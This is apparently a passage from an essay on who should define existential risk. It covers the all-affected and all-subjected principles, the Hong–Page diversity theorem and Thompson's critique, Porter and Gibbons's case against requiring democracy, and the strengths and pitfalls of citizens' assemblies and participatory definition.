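Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, describe the two best-known answers to the question of who should have a say in a democratic decision. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have influence over it or representation in making it. The all-subjected principle limits this to the people the decision binds or coerces.

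In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that the all-affected principle is circular. If a town votes to dam its river, farmers downstream will lose water, so they should have had a vote. If it votes against the dam, nothing changes for them, and they apparently had no claim to one. The town therefore can't know who should vote until the vote is over. Goodin's solution is to include everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome, which he recognized would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

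That is far too broad for most decisions, but extinction could affect anyone. If a definition might influence which dangers governments tackle, all eight billion people have a claim to a say in it. But almost any definition might do this, even one that a philosopher proposes in a seminar and abandons a week later.

The all-subjected principle gives a much shorter list. The list is empty for Bostrom's 2002 paper, and for the American and Californian statutes it contains the citizens of the United States and of California. A treaty would add the citizens of every country that ratified it. But the principle is less convincing for the dangers themselves. If one country allowed an experiment that might kill everyone on earth, foreigners would have every reason to complain, even though that country was not giving them orders.

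It seems reasonable to apply the two principles to different forms of control. People a definition might affect should be able to contest it, and people it binds should also be able to authorize or reject it. On this view, a concept used worldwide doesn't need a global vote unless someone tries to make it binding everywhere.

Future people can't vote, answer a survey or object. Some philosophers also doubt that the all-affected principle covers them, because of the non-identity problem. A large change in policy alters who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. Someone born a century later would not have existed under the other policy, so she can hardly complain that it would have been better for her.

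The political theorist Ludvig Beckman, whom Schmidt and Barrett cite, argues that present governments do not rule future people, because future people can change the laws. His argument applies well to definitions, which a later parliament or philosopher can replace, but poorly to extinction or a permanent tyranny, which nobody could reverse.

Even if future people have a claim to a say, somebody alive today has to speak for them. Schmidt and Barrett mention an estimate of 10^14 future people, or about 10,000 for every person now living, which its proponents consider a lower bound. If proxies cast all those votes, whoever appointed the proxies would control the outcome. The proxies would also have to know what their constituents want, which depends on who those constituents turn out to be. Posthumans would presumably be glad that somebody developed the technology that made them possible, while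 people living through a quiet billion years might be glad it was never developed. Choosing the electorate would therefore require choosing the future first, which is the same circularity that Goodin describes.

A more modest arrangement is to appoint someone who can object, but not vote, on behalf of future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider the long term.

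### Three reasons for democracy

Cremer and Kemp adopt Landemore's account of democracy, in which many people with different ways of thinking have equal power, deliberate together, and then combine their preferences, for example by majority vote. A procedure can be more or less democratic in this sense. They give three reasons for making both research and decisions about existential risk more democratic.

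One reason to include everyone's views is that avoiding extinction, or shaping a good long-term future, is a shared project. Researchers who study the future of *Homo sapiens* have chosen to consider the whole species, so they need compelling arguments for leaving out anyone's views. This reason would apply even if a few philosophers always got the answers right. It is strongest for "long-term potential", because an account of humanity's potential is partly an account of what everyone should aim for.

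Another argument is that democracy protects people against extreme measures. Cremer and Kemp think ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of an intergalactic utopia. They also cite evidence that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and make war less likely. But this evidence concerns whole political systems, with elections and a free press. It doesn't show that a definition would restrain anyone just because an assembly had written it. Democracy's protection also has limits, since the American president has sole power to launch nuclear weapons.

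Their remaining reason is that democratic groups make better judgments. If this held for definitions, it would be the most useful of the three reasons for settling one. The argument relies heavily on a mathematical result.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page published their theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, each person improves a proposed solution as far as her own methods allow. Someone with different methods may then be able to improve it further.

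For example, suppose there are four plans, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a group is equally likely to start from any of them. Alice can turn either of the two worst plans into the plan worth 3, but can't improve on that. Bob can only turn the plan worth 3 into the plan worth 4.

| Starting plan | Alice alone | Bob alone | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
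| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.25 | 2.75 | 4 |

Alice is better than Bob, but two people with Alice's methods would still average 3.25, because they would get stuck in the same place. Alice and Bob together always reach the best plan.

Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a large group drawn at random from a pool of people will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. Everyone in the pool must be fairly competent, the problem must be hard enough that nobody always solves it alone, and wherever one person gets stuck short of the best solution, someone else in the pool must be able to improve on it. Landemore applied this to politics in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argued that since nobody knows in advance which ways of thinking a political problem will require, the safest course is to include everyone, or a random sample if that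 is too many people.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson identified a mistake in the theorem's statement and argued that the corrected result is close to trivial. Hong and Page assume that somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution, so a random group large enough to include all the necessary people is bound to find the best one. They compare this group with one that is in effect many copies of the best individual. In the table above, too, Bob helps Alice only because the example gives him exactly the ability she lacks. Thompson also attributed the results of Hong and Page's computer simulation to randomness rather than diversity, a claim the philosopher Daniel Singer disputed in 2019.

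Thompson's criticism means that we have to observe real assemblies to find out whether they meet the theorem's conditions, because the mathematics can't show it. A trivial theorem can still be true, and most people have sat on a committee where a weaker member noticed what the stronger ones had missed.

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that voters are competent enough. They raise the same doubt about Condorcet's jury theorem, another result that Landemore uses, which concerns majority votes between a right and a wrong answer. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority has about a 74% chance of being right. If each has a 49% chance, the majority's chance falls to about 26%. Schmidt and Barrett point out that the far future may be so hard to predict that experts do little better than anyone else, which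 would strengthen the case for consulting a diverse crowd.

A more basic problem with applying the theorem to a definition is that everyone in Hong and Page's model ranks the solutions in the same order and differs only in how to look for the best one. If Bob thought the plan worth 4 points was worse than the plan worth 3, he would leave Alice's plan alone, and the group would be stuck with it. People who disagree about whether a permanent plateau would be a catastrophe are in the same position. Cremer and Kemp have a good case for diversity in the study of dangers, because a more varied field may well notice causes of extinction that Oxford philosophers have overlooked. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a diverse group to find the correct account of humanity's potential, even if there is one, unless its members could recognize that account when somebody proposed it.

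### An argument against requiring democracy

Porter and Gibbons use existential risk to question whether justice requires democracy at all. They begin with John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society or even which generation they belonged to. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political liberty, including one vote each. Porter and Gibbons argue that they would have a reason not to:

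1. The choosers must pick principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.
2. No generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that made it harder to prevent an existential catastrophe.
3. Voters tend to know little about politics and to reason badly about it, and elections reward politicians who favour the short term, so it is doubtful that democracy always minimizes existential risk.
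4. The choosers therefore have a reason not to require democracy, and to permit experiments with other systems that still protect the other basic liberties.

Such experiments might give more power to well-informed citizens or select officials by lot. Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know that any of these systems would do better. They call the reason significant but say other considerations might outweigh it, such as the way equal political liberty supports people's self-respect.

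One reply is that existing democracies have a better record than existing alternatives. Schmidt and Barrett mention a study that found a strong positive correlation between democracy and how well governments pursue long-run goals. Porter and Gibbons answer that untried systems might do better. That is possible, but a failed experiment with political power can be hard to end, especially for people who have lost the vote.

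Porter and Gibbons's argument also conflicts less with Cremer and Kemp's proposals than it appears to. Porter and Gibbons use "democracy" for systems with equal and universal suffrage, so they count government by lot as undemocratic, whereas Cremer and Kemp would call a well-run citizens' assembly democratic. Members of such an assembly don't have to win the next election, which removes one of the main causes of the short-term thinking that Porter and Gibbons criticize.

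Porter and Gibbons's argument also cannot settle who should define existential risk, because anyone judging the experiments would already need a definition. They define an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop and exercise two capacities that Rawls considered fundamental, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. By this definition, a permanent tyranny would be a catastrophe, but a billion free and peaceful years without new technology would not. A transhumanist would use a different definition and might conclude that a different political system had done best.

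### Longtermism and the right to rule

Schmidt and Barrett ask whether a state that gave great weight to the distant future would still be legitimate, meaning it had the right to rule. On common theories, legitimacy requires citizens' consent, a fair democratic procedure, or a justification all reasonable citizens could accept. Many longtermist policies would fail these tests because most citizens don't share longtermist priorities.

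Efforts to prevent extinction may win democratic authorization, since extinction also threatens people now alive. Preventing a plateau is harder to justify to citizens who are content with human life as it is. Shulman and Thornley's proposal would allow only as much extra spending on the long-term future as citizens were willing to pay for.

Some writers would make legitimacy depend on the stakes. Schmidt and Barrett discuss Ross Mittiga's argument that a state may legitimately use powers in an emergency that it could not use in normal times, and that climate change may be such an emergency. A longtermist could extend this argument to every existential risk. Schmidt and Barrett reply that few theorists think a state can make itself legitimate by doing enough good, and that a permanent emergency might bring about the lasting tyranny that longtermists fear.

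### Four procedures

A public body that wants an authorized definition could get one from a legislature, a citizens' assembly, a survey, or joint work with the people concerned.

| Procedure | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Members have a mandate and can repeal the definition | They represent one country and have little time for details |
| Citizens' assembly | Ordinary people hear evidence and each other's reasons | The few who take part may end up thinking differently from everyone else |
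| Survey | It can reach a large and representative group | Answers depend on the wording, and respondents rarely hear objections |
| Joint definition | The people concerned help to write the text | It works best for a small, identifiable group |

Only the legislature can authorize a binding definition by itself. The other procedures let people participate, but a legislature or agency would have to agree to adopt the results. For example, the UK Office for National Statistics ran an online poll, "What matters to you?", in which citizens judged different measures of well-being, and it consulted their answers when choosing among them. *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (Ohnesorge, 2025) discusses the poll as an indirect way to bring public values into measurement.

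### Defining "thriving" with a charity

In joint definition, the public helps experts write the definition instead of only commenting on a list that experts have drawn up. Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, recommend it for some concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as well-being. They accept that researchers may sometimes treat such a concept as a technical term, such as in highly theoretical work far from application. But they think the people whose lives the research may change should help define its terms when it comes close to policy.

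They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship that wanted to know whether its work helped its clients to thrive. The project began with a survey that asked users of the charity's services what thriving meant to them and what other people misunderstood about it. It drew 1,550 responses. A working group of people who had experienced sudden financial insecurity, charity employees, and academics then interviewed one another, with everyone speaking to at least one person from each of the other two groups. The academics looked for common themes in the 23 interviews, and the whole working group debated and revised the results.

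Another 12 people with experience of hardship examined the draft at a workshop, and the organizers then sent the final report to the charity's users in a second survey. The chair drew up rules of respect to stop the academics from dominating. The project paid participants for their time and planned to credit them as co-authors.

The group agreed on an account of thriving under financial insecurity and drafted possible questions for measuring it, but did not produce a tested scale. The charity had already found that some academic questionnaires were too burdensome for people who urgently needed money, and that standard questions about well-being barely registered the effects of its help. The partners decided that different parts of the charity's work needed different measures, which a single definition from a university would probably have missed.

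The project is good evidence that joint definition is possible, as Alexandrova and Fabian present it, but weaker evidence that clients had equal influence. Most suggestions at the workshop concerned the draft's language and presentation. The working group may have understood people's lives well, or newcomers may have found it hard to challenge a theory that others had spent months building.

Ohnesorge objects that public values can get in the way of accurate measurement. An early intensity scale ranked earthquakes partly by whether they caused "general panic" or a "great disaster". He argues that seismologists developed a proper quantitative scale only by setting such concerns aside and following their theories. This objection matters more for Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition of existential risk, which requires a scale for the value of every possible future, than for research that seeks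 only the probability of an event anyone could recognize, such as the death of every human.

The larger obstacle is the number of people involved. Turn2us could find the people its definition concerned through a newsletter, but a definition of existential risk concerns everybody. Alexandrova and Fabian concede that their method may not suit national or international statistics.

### An assembly for the whole world

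The Global Assembly of 2021 brought together 100 people to discuss how humanity could respond fairly and effectively to the climate and ecological crisis. Its organizers, a coalition of civil society groups and researchers, used a lottery to pick 100 places around the world, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. Local organizations near those places recruited candidates, and a second lottery selected the members to match the world's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. They met online over about eleven weeks, with interpreters.

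The members agreed on a declaration, which the organizers presented at the UN climate summit in Glasgow that November. It called for a right to a clean and healthy environment, and for laws making the severe destruction of nature a crime. So people with very different lives and languages can deliberate about a global problem and agree on a text. But no government had promised to follow their recommendations, so the members didn't authorize anyone to do anything.

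### What can go wrong

Somebody has to write the question before the public can answer it. The organizers of the Global Assembly chose the climate and ecological crisis as its subject, not war or poverty. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to set safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Their recommendations became the basis for much American regulation. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, reports that about 150 molecular biologists and only one bioethicist attended, and that the agenda omitted biological warfare and gene therapy. A perfectly representative assembly could produce equally narrow results if its organizers had already removed the awkward subjects.

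Random selection can also leave out small groups. A people of eight million makes up a thousandth of humanity, so an assembly of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any of its members. If Schuster and Woods are right that the loss of a people diminishes humanity's future, those most exposed to that loss would usually be absent when the assembly discussed it. Reserved seats would help, but a majority could still outvote their holders. It could also neglect future generations, who would have no seats.

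An official definition may also be hard to correct. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed a problem with Bostrom's 2013 wording and proposed a different one in 2015. If a world assembly had approved the 2013 wording, they might have had to wait for another assembly to change it, or officials might have kept using a definition with a known fault. A public body can reduce this danger by giving its definition an expiry date and, in keeping with Queloz and Bieber's demand for a limited domain, applying it only to its own work.

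Finally, organizers may hold an assembly for show. Alexandrova and Fabian warn that participation can turn into box-ticking or public relations. A funder that had already chosen its grants could invite the public to discuss humanity's future and then quote whichever remarks supported its choices. As one safeguard, the funder could announce beforehand how it will use the results and then explain any departure from them.

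### What must humanity not lose?

An assembly on existential risk could ask its members what humanity must not lose. Organizers could run several assemblies at once and ask some of them which futures would be unacceptable, to check how much the question affected the answers. Cremer and Kemp suggest that identifying dystopias most people would reject may be easier than agreeing on humanity's potential.

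Members would first list possible losses, before hearing from any expert. They might name human life, political freedom, particular peoples and languages, other species, or the chance of reaching the stars. They would then hear from transhumanists, people who would welcome a quiet future, members of small peoples, and someone appointed to object on behalf of later generations. Members would then vote on each loss separately, and dissenters would publish their reasons. The organizers would repeat the exercise every ten years.

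Votes on separate losses would be more useful than a vote on one definition. Suppose 97 of 100 members regarded extinction as a catastrophe, 90 regarded permanent tyranny as one, and 40 regarded a permanent end to technological progress as one. A public agency could then include the first two in its definition and report the third separately as disputed. If its legislature approved, the agency would have an authorized definition for its own grants and reports.

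The assembly would also provide rough evidence of what people think about a humanity that survives but stops developing. Neither side in the dispute has this evidence now. If 60 members of a truly random assembly of 100 denied that this would be a catastrophe, the share of humanity who would agree with them after the same discussions could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Similar results from several assemblies asked different questions would be more convincing.

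A vote could not establish how likely any of these losses is, since that depends on pathogens, weapons and machines rather than on what people want. A list of losses also would not show which trade-offs people would accept, such as a surveillance system that made extinction less likely but tyranny more likely. The organizers could ask the members about such trade-offs directly, but the answers would depend on estimates that experts dispute.

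The assembly could not consent on behalf of people who don't exist yet, or show that its majority was morally right. Philosophers could still argue that the members had made a mistake, and the next assembly might agree with them.
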